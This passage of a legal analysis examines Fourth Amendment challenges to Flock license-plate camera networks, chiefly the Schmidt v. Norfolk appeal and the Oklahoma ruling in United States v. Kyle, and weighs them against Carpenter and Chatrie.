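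*Chatrie* undermines *Porter* less than the dates of the two decisions suggest. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that a geofence was a search, two years before the Supreme Court agreed in *Chatrie*. In *Porter*, Smith cited the Fifth Circuit's decision and noted that even a brief snapshot of someone's location can be highly sensitive, but he ruled for the police because ten cameras captured so much less than a phone does. *Chatrie* therefore doesn't contradict his starting point. A judge who asks what a system can record could accept all of Kagan's reasoning and still rule for the police in Gautier, though perhaps not in Cleveland.

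In *McCarthy*, the Massachusetts justices cared about what a camera network could reveal, as Kagan did in *Chatrie*. But they expected to decide case by case how many cameras were too many, and Kagan thought that drawing a similar line for phone data would be unworkable.

Porter has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The docket for *Elijah Porter, Applicant v. United States* (2026) shows that Justice Alito gave Porter's lawyers until July 15, 2026, to file, so they had about two weeks to take *Chatrie* into account. The petition, listed as No. 26-5121 in SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on July 20, 2026* (2026), challenges an officer's access to a database that "indiscriminately collects and stores" location history. No order granting or denying the petition had been found by early December.

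The justices could also send the case back without hearing it. On June 30, as Mealey's reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026), they vacated two decisions and told the lower courts to reconsider them in light of *Chatrie*. But both of those cases were about geofences, which *Chatrie* addressed directly. This case would also be a poor one for deciding whether historical queries need a warrant, because it involves an alert about a wanted man in a town with ten cameras. A refusal to hear it would not mean that the justices agree with Smith.

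*Sturdivant*, now before the Sixth Circuit, would be a better test because it involves a large network and six weeks of sightings. EFF and the ACLU filed a brief for the defense on November 9, as Crocker (2026) explains in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*. They describe a national network that constantly tracks drivers and argue that using it is a search. They will have to persuade the court that its own precedent in *Ellison*, which covers a car's registration, does not extend to the car's travels.

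Lawyers for a man convicted of armed robbery in Texas have asked a federal appeals court to void his conviction over a warrantless Flock search (Runnels, 2026, *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*). Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, where a three-judge panel ordinarily has to follow an earlier panel's decision. To win, he would probably have to show that his case differs from *Porter* or that *Chatrie* has displaced it.

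## Is Norfolk's camera network a search of every driver?

Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran, drives around Norfolk, Virginia, to church, the supermarket, a shooting range and his daughter's high school. Crystal Arrington, a health care worker from nearby Portsmouth, often takes clients to appointments in the city. Norfolk police did not suspect either of them of anything. In October 2024, Schmidt and Arrington sued the city and its police chief, Mark Talbot, over the Flock cameras that photograph them on these trips. A federal judge ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* in January 2026, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit.

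### Suing over a query that never happened

Schmidt and Arrington had no particular query to challenge, so they challenged the network itself. They argued that photographing every passing car and storing the results is a search of everyone who drives in Norfolk. The judge therefore had to consider what the cameras could reveal, whereas a judge in a criminal case reviews one query and the evidence it produced. The city also couldn't rely on the good-faith exception, which only protects evidence from suppression.

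If Norfolk loses the case, it could not easily fix the problem by getting warrants, because no warrant could particularly describe everyone who will drive through an intersection next month. The city would probably have to switch the cameras off or stop storing sightings of cars that match no hot list. The drivers' lawyers seem willing to accept the second option. They write in the Institute for Justice's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) that flagging stolen cars, or cars registered to people with open warrants, does not make law-abiding people less secure.

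The drivers first had to prove standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. Because they wanted an order about the future, they also had to show that the injury would probably continue. The City of Norfolk's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that they had suffered no such injury. Police had never looked up their plates, and neither driver planned to do anything that would give police a reason to.

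Judge Mark Davis accepted half of that argument. He held that the drivers could not challenge warrantless queries, because none had happened and none was imminent. But they had standing to challenge the photographing and the storage, because the cameras photographed them every time they passed. A federal judge in Illinois had made the same distinction in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* (2025). Davis also relied on a Fourth Circuit decision that let the Wikimedia Foundation sue the National Security Agency for intercepting and copying its communications. That court treated the copying as the injury, without asking whether anyone at the agency read the messages.

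Davis may have been too quick to dismiss the risk from queries. Police never typed in Schmidt's or Arrington's plates, but officers can also search by a car's description or call up every car that passed one camera. Officers ran more than 230,000 searches before a police official first checked the search logs in May 2025. Schmidt and Arrington were among the 5 percent of drivers whom the cameras photographed most often, so their cars could easily have appeared in some of the results. But their lawyers told Davis that the lack of queries didn't matter, because the suit was about the tracking itself.

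The drivers also had to show that the network invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. The city did not dispute that the drivers personally expected privacy, or that *Carpenter* protects "the whole of their physical movements," but it argued that its cameras could not capture anything close to that.

### An early win, on assumed facts

On February 5, 2025, Davis refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, and the drivers had claimed that the cameras kept a running 30-day record of all their movements. In *Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2025), Davis reasoned that if this was true, a reasonable person could believe that Norfolk was violating the expectation that *Carpenter* protects. He called the alleged facts "notably similar" to those in *Carpenter*, according to an Institute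 for Justice announcement (2025).

Davis found only that the claim was plausible, a much lower standard than likely, and later wrote that his decision was not "a tacit merits ruling." Some supporters read too much into the ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, headlined its summary *Vehicle Fingerprinting Through Pervasive Camera Surveillance Likely Violates Fourth Amendment, Court Finds*.

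Flock asked to join the case as a defendant, and Davis denied the request in May 2025. Lawyers who had represented Flock in that request then joined the city's defense, according to the court docket and the signature page of the city's brief. The city's arguments are therefore probably close to the ones Flock would have made.

### How much did the cameras record?

In 2022 a Norfolk police executive decided to rent 20 cameras. The plan grew to 172 as the department found money for better coverage, and in 2024 the city got four more, for a total of 176. The drivers' lawyers count 175 because one of the four isn't active. The cameras stand in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near freeway ramps. The police chose sites with high rates of violent crime, added cameras on the main roads into and out of the city, and tried to make the cameras hard for criminals to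 avoid. The police can also see data from 43 Flock cameras that others operate in Norfolk.

Between February 19 and early July 2025, Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 324 times, which Davis rounded to 325. Schmidt's car was photographed about 3.5 times a day over 134 days, and Arrington's about 2.4 times a day over 135 days. The city's expert, the labor economist Valentin Estevez, got slightly lower averages of 3.2 and 2.1 by counting only complete plate readings and leaving out repeat photographs that the same camera took within a minute.

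The table compares the drivers' figures with the phone records that the Supreme Court has protected. The last column uses 60 records because Google's Location History would produce about that many in the two hours at issue in *Chatrie*.

| | Records per day | Records in 21 days | Time to collect 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location History in *Chatrie* | 720 | 15,120 | 2 hours |
| CSLI in *Carpenter* | 101 | 2,121 | 14 hours |
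| Arrington, all Flock cameras in the region | 6.3 | 132 | 10 days |
| Schmidt, Norfolk's cameras | 3.5 | 74 | 17 days |
| Arrington, Norfolk's cameras | 2.4 | 50 | 25 days |

Carpenter's phone companies logged his phone about 29 times as often as Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's car, and 42 times as often as they recorded Arrington's. Davis put the difference at 30 to 50 times. Three weeks of Norfolk sightings contain roughly as many records as the two hours of location data that the Court protected in *Chatrie*, but they reveal less about a person's movements. Sixty points taken two minutes apart trace where a person went that afternoon, while 60 sightings over several weeks mostly show a car at one intersection and then, hours later, at another.

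Arrington lives outside Norfolk, and Flock cameras across the region recorded her 849 times in the same period (third row), more than twice the Norfolk total. Virginia police agencies can share plate data, so a Norfolk detective might see many of those records too. Davis's comparison used only records from Norfolk's cameras.

### What a daily average leaves out

The Institute for Justice's lawyers prefer to compare hourly rates, because a phone produces records even while its owner sleeps or sits at a desk, while cameras can record a car only when someone is driving it, which the Institute puts at about an hour a day. Carpenter's 101 records a day work out to 4.2 an hour. If Schmidt drives for an hour a day, the cameras catch him about 3.5 times in that hour, and the lawyers call the two rates roughly the same. The hourly rate corrects a real distortion but creates another, because it averages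 the phone's records over 24 hours and the car's over one, which hides the fact that the phone also covered the other 23 hours.

The city's average gap between sightings has a similar problem. On days when the cameras caught the drivers more than once, the gap averaged 45 to 50 minutes. The drivers' lawyers describe a hypothetical commuter photographed twice, 15 minutes apart, on the way to work, and twice again, 15 minutes apart, on the way home eight and a half hours later. The average gap is three hours because it includes the workday, even though the photographs on each drive are only 15 minutes apart.

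The sightings were also less evenly spread than an average suggests. Norfolk's cameras did not photograph Arrington on nearly two-thirds of days, so they must have photographed her about six times a day, on average, on the rest. Police could learn a fair amount about the days with sightings but nothing about the others.

The number of trips that pass a camera is a better measure of the network's reach than the amount of road the cameras cover. The city calculated that its cameras cover 0.1138 percent of Norfolk's more than nine million feet of road, or about 58 feet per camera, which is roughly the stretch each one can see. But a tollbooth also covers very little of a highway, and it still records everyone who drives through. Talbot himself told the city council in 2023 that drivers would have a hard time going any real distance in Norfolk without passing a camera.

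A count of sightings also leaves out each camera's location. One photograph taken beside a clinic can reveal more about a driver than 50 taken on a freeway ramp. According to the city's evidence, only 16 of its cameras are in areas zoned exclusively for housing, which is somewhat reassuring for drivers. But clinics and houses of worship are often on busy commercial roads, where most of the cameras are.

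### Can police fill in the gaps?

Chad Higdon-Topaz, a professor of applied mathematics working on behalf of the drivers, used regional transportation data to simulate more than 15,000 realistic trips within Norfolk. About 79 percent passed at least one camera. He counted 55 percent of all trips as "reconstructible" because they passed at least two cameras, so an officer could infer the route between the first and the last.

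He then considered a person who repeatedly drives the same six trips. The chance that police could reconstruct at least one was 99.4 percent, at least two 94.4 percent, and at least three 77.9 percent. These figures are high because police have six trips to try. If they had a 45 percent chance of failing to reconstruct each trip, and the trips were independent, the chance of failing on all six would be 0.45 to the sixth power, which is less than 1 percent. Real trips aren't independent, because most begin or end at home. Someone who lives far from the nearest camera could have several regular trips that all go unrecorded. Higdon-Topaz found that in other parts of the city, police could reconstruct almost every trip.

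"Reconstruct" is also too strong a word for what the analysis did. Higdon-Topaz meant that navigation software could find the fastest route between two cameras. He testified that it would be speculation to say which way a particular driver had gone. The City of Norfolk points out that, by his own figures, for more than 70 percent of the simulated trips police could not reconstruct even half the route. The method also leaves out everything before the first camera and after the last, and these are usually the most private parts of a trip. A trip to a doctor, for example, is sensitive because of where it ends.

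The drivers' other expert, crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, used the cameras' actual sightings of them. Flock cameras recorded Arrington fourteen times in one day. One sighting showed her heading into her father's neighborhood, and another showed her leaving about an hour later. Wheeler inferred that she had visited her father and roughly how long she stayed. Estevez's method would count that hour as a gap in the data. A phone would have produced a few more records during the visit, but they would only have shown that she was still there.

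Wheeler also identified Schmidt's supermarket trips from a recurring pattern. He noted that police can also learn from missing sightings, because drivers can't reach certain places without passing a camera.

The city replied that the drivers' lawyers had told Wheeler which places mattered before he looked at the data. Even then, there was only one that he was willing to say the drivers had visited. He did not use the sightings to identify Schmidt's home, church or gun range, or the medical appointments of Arrington's clients. This is a serious weakness in his analysis. It would have been far more convincing to give an analyst only the 475 sightings and ask where the driver lived, shopped and worshipped.

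Still, detectives usually have some information already. They can look up a car's registered address, and they often know who a suspect's relatives are. An officer who knew where Arrington's father lived could have drawn the same conclusion as Wheeler. Norfolk police already use the system this way. One officer testified in a state case that he had worked out a suspect's route from Flock data and used it to disprove the suspect's account. In another investigation, officers followed plate sightings to a neighborhood and used nearby video to find the suspect in a house.

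On this evidence, Norfolk's sightings are useful for checking a theory about a driver police already know something about, but much less useful for revealing the life of someone unknown to them. *Carpenter* gives the drivers some help, since Roberts held that obtaining coarse phone records was a search even though the government had to combine them with other information. Both sides can also cite a Fourth Circuit decision on surveillance of a whole city.

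### The planes over Baltimore

In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), community advocates challenged a program that photographed Baltimore from the air. A contractor's planes covered about 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, and the contractor stored the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots. To identify one, police had to follow it to an address or match it with information from street cameras, license plate readers, or other sources.

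Baltimore had ended the program by the time the full Fourth Circuit heard the case, but the police still had some of the images. A closely divided court held that the advocates would probably succeed in showing that police needed a warrant to use them. The majority wrote that "*Carpenter* applies squarely" because the planes tracked everyone's outdoor movements. The planes did not fly at night or in bad weather, and an analyst needed hours to trace a few hours of someone's day. These limits did not change the outcome, because most people move around mostly in the daytime and follow regular routines, so police could often resume tracking them the next morning.

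Schmidt and Arrington rely on the majority's distinction between short-term tracking and prolonged tracking that can reveal "intimate details through habits and patterns." They argue that, under this standard, gaps in the record don't prevent tracking from being a search if police can still work out a person's routine. The majority also considered what police could deduce by combining the images with other sources. Schmidt and Arrington say Norfolk's cameras allow the same kind of deduction and make it easier, because an officer can type in a plate instead of following a dot.

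The city argues that its cameras record less than the planes did. While flying, the planes recorded the full path of every car and pedestrian outdoors in nearly all of Baltimore. Norfolk's cameras record cars at 75 places and don't record pedestrians. The majority also said people understand that security cameras may film them on the street and that an officer may follow them for a while, and the city argues that its cameras are similarly ordinary.

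Another argument for the city is that a search doesn't happen until an officer looks at the images, so nobody has searched Schmidt and Arrington yet. The Fourth Circuit wrote that Baltimore police conducted a search when they *accessed* the images, and Schmidt and Arrington have standing to challenge only the earlier step, when the cameras take photographs and the system stores them. Their lawyers answer that the government could then record every phone call in the country, as long as it got a warrant before listening. That is a strong answer, although a phone call is private from the start, unlike a car on a public road.

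### Davis rules for the city: "not today"

Both sides asked Davis to decide the case without a trial, and the federal government filed a statement supporting the city. Davis ruled for Norfolk on January 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026).

Davis began with the city's timing argument. Photographs that nobody looks at reveal nothing about where a person went, so the city would plainly win if only the collection of photographs counted. Davis assumed in the drivers' favor, without deciding, that he should consider everything an officer could learn by searching the database, and he still ruled for the city.

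In his view, surveillance of public places becomes a search only when it records "the whole, or nearly the whole," of where someone goes. He wrote that Norfolk's system has "many thousands more blind spots than it has 'unblinking eyes,'" borrowing the last phrase from the drivers' brief. He compared the system to covering every aerial photograph of Baltimore with a sheet of black paper that has 75 or 176 holes punched in it. Even five or ten sightings a day would not usually show where a trip started or ended, or where the driver stopped along the way.

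Davis accepted that a well-placed camera could link a car to one church or one business. But a lawful police camera outside a church would also show who worships there, and nobody thinks that alone makes the camera unconstitutional. He quoted *Maynard*'s warning about police who can learn whether someone is a weekly churchgoer, a heavy drinker, an unfaithful husband and a medical patient, and emphasized that the warning was about learning *all* such facts, not just one.

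He also rejected what he called the drivers' jigsaw theory. He reasoned that if police have to interview neighbors, follow a suspect or collect doorbell video to complete the picture, those methods, not the plate cameras, reveal the person's life. In Baltimore, by contrast, once police had identified a dot, the aerial images themselves showed where it went.

That distinction works well for a driver like Schmidt, about whom the sightings alone revealed little, but less well for Arrington's visit to her father. An officer would need only her father's address to learn the rest from the plate data, including how long she stayed. Davis would probably reply that one visit is not all her movements. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his test, which requires a nearly complete record of a driver's movements, though *Beautiful Struggle* does not clearly require one.

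Davis limited his ruling to the network as it stood. He asked when plate surveillance would become too intrusive and answered "not today," at least in Norfolk. In a footnote, he wrote that if a city had cameras at one street corner after another, the outcome might follow the *Jones* concurrences. Judges in *Martin* and *Sturdivant* had given similar warnings.

Davis did not say how many cameras would make the network a search, so Norfolk cannot tell how close it is to that number. According to the drivers' lawyers, the deputy police chief wrote that the department would consider new camera locations as money became available, and an internal message said that police were "in desperate need of more cameras." Davis took some reassurance from Virginia's 2025 law, which limits searches to listed purposes and shortens how long data is kept. He said that such limits do not bind judges but offer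 some evidence of what the public considers reasonable.

A city spokesperson told Courthouse News, in *Judge holds Norfolk's license plate reader use constitutional*, that the police department's use of the cameras was "fully compliant with the Constitution." That slightly overstates the ruling, because Davis found that these two drivers could not challenge queries, and he ruled only on the evidence about the current network.

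### The appeal

Schmidt and Arrington appealed in February 2026, in case No. 26-1227, and filed their opening brief on April 13. They mainly argue that Davis used the wrong test. They note that he mentioned "habits and patterns" only once, when summarizing their position. They want the court to replace his test of a nearly complete record with three questions drawn from *Carpenter*: whether the technology can reveal intimate details, whether it is cheap and easy compared with human surveillance, and whether it lets police look into the past.

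The third is easy for them, since the system stores sightings of everyone. On cost, they calculate that Norfolk pays $437,500 a year for 175 cameras, while watching the same spots around the clock would take 525 entry-level officers and more than $32 million in salaries. That assumes one officer per camera, though one officer could watch an intersection with four cameras. With one officer for each of the 75 clusters, the same method gives about $13.8 million, which is still more than 30 times the price of the cameras, and the officers would not be keeping a searchable record.

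The first question is the hard one, and it revives the experts' dispute. The drivers' best hope may be a partial win, in which the Fourth Circuit agrees that Davis demanded too complete a record and sends the case back for him to apply a different test. The judges could also accept the drivers' test and still find that 75 clusters reveal too little. A three-judge panel must follow *Beautiful Struggle* whichever way it rules, because the full court decided that case.

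The drivers also argue that "search" should have its ordinary meaning from when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Samuel Johnson's 18th-century dictionary defined it as an inquiry or an "act of seeking," and under Norfolk's contract with Flock, the cameras are for investigating and preventing crime. On this view, even Googling a suspect is a search, but a reasonable one, because anyone could do it and it threatens nobody's security. The drivers argue that recording everyone without suspicion is unreasonable because it resembles the general warrants the founders hated, which let officers search whomever they liked. Davis rejected this argument because the Supreme Court's *Katz* test controls, and it also binds the Fourth Circuit. The drivers are mainly preserving the point for the Supreme Court.

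Several groups filed supporting briefs a week later:

- The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* page describes a brief, filed with its Virginia affiliate and EFF, about how agencies combine plate data in connected databases that keep it for different lengths of time.
- EPIC (2026) argues that police can combine plate data with other records to infer who people are and whom they associate with.
- The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* asks the court to call the program a search so that the Constitution places some limits on it.
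- The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes government overreach, calls the network a "digital dragnet," as the Tampa Free Press reports in *Eyes in the Sky*.

The Cato Institute also supports the drivers and stresses how few keystrokes it takes to chart someone's movements. The Innocence Project's brief also warns that plates can be misread. The drivers thus have both libertarian and progressive supporters, but most of the briefs' arguments about linked databases go beyond the evidence Davis considered, which was what Norfolk's cameras had recorded. An appeals court usually reviews the same record.

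The city had already answered many of these points in its September 2025 brief. It argued that police don't need a warrant for every tool that helps them draw an inference, and that an officer who sees a car on the street can infer that its driver is in the area. Davis's opinion strengthens that argument because he found that the city would win even if a judge considered everything the database could reveal.

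The April briefs all predate *Chatrie*, which could help either side. Kagan's focus on what officials can find in a database supports the drivers' view that the lack of a query should not end the case, while the city can point to the gaps in its plate records. As of early December 2026, there was no known filing about *Chatrie* in this appeal and no known Fourth Circuit decision. On November 25, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) still described a disagreement among trial judges.

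The federal appeals court in Chicago may rule on the question before the Fourth Circuit does. In September, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate cameras* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that the court was about to take up a challenge to Illinois's license plate readers. The case appears to be *Scholl*, which Davis relied on for both standing and the merits. A reversal would not bind the Fourth Circuit, but it would remove some of the support for his ruling.

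Norfolk could also end the dispute by canceling its Flock contract, since the judges might then find that there was nothing left to decide. Campaigners rallied in October to press the city to cancel, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026). The court still decided *Beautiful Struggle* after Baltimore's flights ended because police had kept some of the images. In Norfolk, the stored sightings would normally expire within 21 days, leaving only those officers had downloaded or saved for a case. Police say they have never looked up either Schmidt or Arrington outside the lawsuit.

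## Why did an Oklahoma judge throw out a Flock search?

A sheriff's deputy in Oklahoma looked up a driver named Melisa Kyle, whereas Norfolk police never looked up Schmidt or Arrington. The deputy knew only that Kyle's car had a California license plate. On October 1, 2026, in *United States v. Kyle*, Judge Sara Hill of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma ruled that his query was an unconstitutional search. Unless the government wins its appeal, prosecutors cannot use the 91 pounds of methamphetamine that deputies found in the car.

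### A California plate near Tulsa

On May 10, 2026, Tulsa County Deputy Freddie Alaniz was parked beside a highway when a Mazda SUV with California plates drove past. He followed it, and Hill found that the plate was his only reason for doing so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*. The Mazda was a rental, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026). Rental cars often carry plates from states where the driver has never lived, so the plate was an even weaker clue than usual.

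Alaniz could search two plate-reader systems, Flock and Vehicle Manager. The systems gave him at least 30 days of sightings from several states, according to *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows* (Gougherty, 2026). He ran the Mazda's plate through Flock and got more than 50 sightings from the previous month. They showed a short trip from Locust Grove, Oklahoma, to the California–Arizona border and back toward Missouri.

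Alaniz pulled Kyle over for a traffic violation and gave her a warning. He told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. When she refused to let him search the car, he held her there for a drug-sniffing dog. Officers searched the Mazda and arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. The county sheriff, Vic Regalado, gave the figure of 91 pounds at a press conference, which West (2026) covered in *Tulsa County sheriff weighs in as FLOCK camera ruling heads to appeals*.

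News reports differ on what the traffic violation was and when Alaniz saw it. Constantin says Kyle was following another car too closely. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, says Kyle changed lanes without signaling and Alaniz saw this before he ran the plate. Most accounts say the search came first. Jacob Sullum of Reason writes that Alaniz entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had seen no violation and had no evidence to justify an investigation. Caldwell (2026), in *Oklahoma federal judge rules Tulsa County deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment*, also says Alaniz allegedly entered the plate before seeing any infraction. That order fits Hill's finding that the California plate was all Alaniz knew about the car when he searched.

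The order of events makes little difference to whether the query was legal. Alaniz lacked probable cause either way, because a bad lane change isn't evidence of a crime that a month of travel records could help prove. The order does matter for judging Flock's safeguards. The requirement to give a reason did not stop a deputy who had none, but the case code that Flock plans to require might have, since there was no case yet.

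### The stop and the query

Kyle asked Hill to suppress the evidence. Hill upheld the traffic stop, and Regalado correctly told reporters that its validity was not in dispute. But Hill found that Alaniz had violated the Fourth Amendment twice, by keeping Kyle at the roadside and by running the query.

A traffic stop is a seizure of the driver, and police can't extend it just to look for other crimes. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that officers may not prolong a finished stop for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard than probable cause but still requires specific facts. According to Smalley, Alaniz relied mainly on the travel history from Flock. Hill held that Alaniz lacked reasonable suspicion.

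An appeals court might never reach her separate finding about the query. If it agrees that Alaniz lacked reasonable suspicion even with the travel history, the long stop was illegal and the drugs stay out of evidence, so the court would not have to decide whether the Flock query was a search that needed a warrant. If it thinks the trip to California was suspicious, it will probably have to rule on the query too, because police generally can't use the results of an illegal search to justify a longer stop.

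### How Hill got past *Knotts*

Hill acknowledged that most of the case law was against her. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, had decided the question, and nearly every court that had considered it had ruled for the police. Constantin says those courts include three other federal courts in Oklahoma, but probably means three rulings, since the state has only two federal trial courts besides Hill's.

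Those courts relied on *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, for the rule that drivers can't expect privacy in their movements on public roads. Hill relied on the question *Knotts* left open about "dragnet-type law enforcement practices." The officers in *Knotts* already suspected the men they were following, and they tracked one drum of chloroform on one trip. Hill wrote that Flock gathers information on "all vehicles that pass by any network-connected camera" and provides it to police on demand. She concluded that plate readers were "approaching" such a dragnet.

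The cautious word "approaching" gives the government an argument. Rehnquist said the Court could consider different principles once dragnets appeared, and a technology that is only approaching a dragnet arguably hasn't reached that point. But Hill also called Flock "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" as it exists now, and she could point to a deputy who had already obtained a month of records on a driver nobody suspected.

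She then turned to the phone cases. The usual reason for not applying *Carpenter* to plate readers is that anyone can see a car on the road. Hill replied that phones also move "in public places where people can see you in plain view," and the Supreme Court protected their location records anyway. This is a good but partial answer, because phones also go indoors with their owners, and Kagan gave that fact a lot of weight in *Chatrie*. Hill conceded that plate readers record people's movements in less detail than phones do, but she gave more weight to the fact that both regularly record people's locations and let police look back at them later.

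Hill wrote that a driver's expectation of privacy is reasonable because society already accepts an expectation of freedom from "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance while in public." In her view, plate readers become a constitutional problem when police "indiscriminately and passively" log where people go for weeks and can later search the results for any purpose. She added that plate records can reveal visits to doctors, lawyers, fertility clinics and casinos.

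As news reports describe them, the sightings of Kyle's car mainly revealed a long drive. The government could argue that the chance of revealing a clinic visit was only a potential invasion of privacy, which is not a search under *Karo*. Hill's best response comes from *Chatrie*, where Kagan wrote that whether something is a search can't depend on what it happens to find. Alaniz didn't know what the query would return, and if Kyle had spent the month driving to a fertility clinic, Alaniz would have learned that instead.

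Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, the law professor who had predicted that *Chatrie* would strengthen challenges to plate readers, told Smalley that the ruling was "a direct result" of that decision. He said Hill had chosen to see a tracking system and "not just a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters." That choice explains much of the disagreement among judges. Those who see a camera compare a query to an officer reading a license plate, as Calabrese did in *Sturdivant*, while those who see a tracking system compare it to the GPS device in *Jones* or the phone records in *Carpenter*.

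### Fewer sightings than in cases the police won

Hill found that the query invaded Kyle's reasonable expectation of privacy in the totality of her physical movements. Yet 50 sightings in 30 days is only about 1.7 a day. Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's car about twice as often, and the sightings in *Slaybaugh* were about as frequent as Schmidt's, but Schmidt and Slaybaugh both lost. A judge who relied on the number of sightings alone would probably have ruled against Kyle as well.

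The gaps between sightings were also large. The drive from Locust Grove to the California border and back is roughly 2,400 miles, so even if all 50 sightings came from that one trip, cameras recorded the Mazda only about once every 50 miles. They recorded nothing of what Kyle did after she parked. Davis, the judge in the Norfolk case, would have asked whether police had obtained "the whole, or nearly the whole," of her movements, and they had not come close to that.

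The two judges disagree about the law, since a larger number of sightings did not persuade Davis. His test protects drivers only from a nearly complete record. Hill was willing to find a search in a sparse record that covered a long time and a wide area. Her approach better reflects how police use these records. Alaniz wanted to know only where the car had been and how quickly it had come back, and a handful of highway cameras could show him that.

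But Hill's conclusion about the *totality* of Kyle's movements is hard to reconcile with 50 sightings. Her argument would have been stronger if she had relied only on Kagan's reasoning that a search doesn't depend on how much the police obtain. But she would then have had to explain why that reasoning applies to cars, a question *Chatrie* did not decide.

The rental creates another problem because a plate log records a car's trips no matter who is driving. If Kyle had rented the Mazda a week before the stop, most of that month's records would show other customers' trips, and she generally couldn't object on their behalf. Flock's argument that a plate doesn't identify a driver is stronger for a rental car than for a family pickup. But it doesn't help the government much with the trip to the border, because Alaniz attributed that trip to Kyle when he questioned her and decided to hold her.

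### Which queries does the ruling cover?

According to Smalley, Hill held that officers need a warrant for *some* searches of plate data. Ferguson likewise described the ruling as the first to require a warrant "in some circumstances." Hill's ruling clearly covers queries like Alaniz's, which returned a month of sightings from several states. It is less clear whether she would require a warrant to check where the blue pickup was on the afternoon of a burglary.

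Her wording supports both answers. She wrote of an "extended period of time" and stressed that Alaniz had received an entire month of data. This suggests a threshold, as in the mosaic theory, and a single afternoon would probably fall below it. But she also objected that Flock collects records on everyone and provides them to police on demand, which is just as true when an officer asks for one afternoon. *Chatrie*, which she cited repeatedly, protected two hours of phone records.

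The narrower reading is safer, because Hill had only a long query before her. A judge's broader statements can persuade other judges, but they don't decide cases with different facts. The narrower reading also leaves officers with the problem Kerr identified in 2012, because she did not say whether two weeks of sightings, or a month from a single city, would be too much.

The lack of suspicion probably made Kyle's case more appealing, but it doesn't determine whether a query is a search. An officer's reasons matter later, when a court decides whether the search was lawful. Under Hill's ruling, even a detective with a good lead would need a warrant to get a month of sightings from several states, though the lead would make the warrant easier to get.

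*Kyle* also has little effect on hot-list alerts, since no alert prompted Alaniz to follow the Mazda. Hill's criticism of indiscriminate collection could apply to the cameras themselves, but she was ruling on a motion to suppress evidence and did not order the cameras switched off. Tulsa County can still use them to find stolen cars.

### Why good faith did not save the evidence

The good-faith exception, which keeps evidence admissible when officers reasonably relied on a warrant or on binding law, fits this case poorly. Alaniz had no warrant, and the Tenth Circuit had never approved warrantless plate queries. The other Oklahoma rulings came from trial judges, whose decisions aren't binding precedent.

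The government's best argument would be that *Knotts* was binding law when Alaniz ran the plate, seven weeks before the Court decided *Chatrie*. Regalado made a similar argument when he publicly defended his deputy, saying that Alaniz had followed department policy and state and federal law "at the time of the stop."

But *Knotts* expressly left dragnets undecided, and *Carpenter* had already established in 2018 that the Fourth Amendment can protect a long record of someone's public movements. An officer who relies on *Knotts* to search a month of stored records is extending it beyond what the Court approved.

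Even if the government had won on that point, the ruling would have excused only the query. Prosecutors would still have had to justify keeping Kyle at the roadside after Alaniz gave her a warning, and the case law on plate readers doesn't cover how long a traffic stop can last.

### An Alabama judge disagrees

Defense lawyers quickly tried to use *Kyle* elsewhere. A defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity asked Bill Lewis, a federal trial judge in the Middle District of Alabama, to suppress the results of a plate-reader query and any evidence that came from it. Lewis refused in late November. According to Sanders, Lewis wrote that he found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive.

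Lewis relied on the rule from *Knotts* about public roads. He wrote that the system records a car only when it passes a camera, and that even then only "a small amount of information is collected and retained." He saw each sighting as a snapshot of a car at one moment and did not regard Flock as round-the-clock surveillance.

Hill had written that if plate readers kept spreading, they could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city." Lewis answered that a court has to rule on present facts and "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for Flock.

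Lewis was right that a judge shouldn't suppress evidence today because of a network that someone might build later. Davis took the same position in Norfolk when he answered "not today." But Lewis overstated the point. Roberts wrote in *Carpenter* that the Court's rule had to allow for better systems already in use or in development, so a judge may consider where a technology is heading. Hill's ruling also doesn't depend on the drones, because the query before her had already returned more than 50 sightings from several states.

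Hill and Lewis seem to mostly agree about how Flock works. Both accept that it records cars only when they pass a camera, and that it records less than a phone does. Lewis looked at each photograph and saw very little information, while Hill looked at what a deputy can do by searching a month of photographs. Lewis also applied the rule about public roads from *Knotts*, but Hill thought the exception that *Knotts* left open had become relevant.

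None of the reasons Sanders reports addresses *Chatrie*, which makes the Alabama ruling a weaker guide to what other judges will do. *Chatrie* most undermined the argument that a query returns only a small amount of information. Lewis could still distinguish that case because plate readers don't follow people indoors, but a judge choosing between his view and Hill's will want to know why the Supreme Court's ruling on phones doesn't apply to cars.

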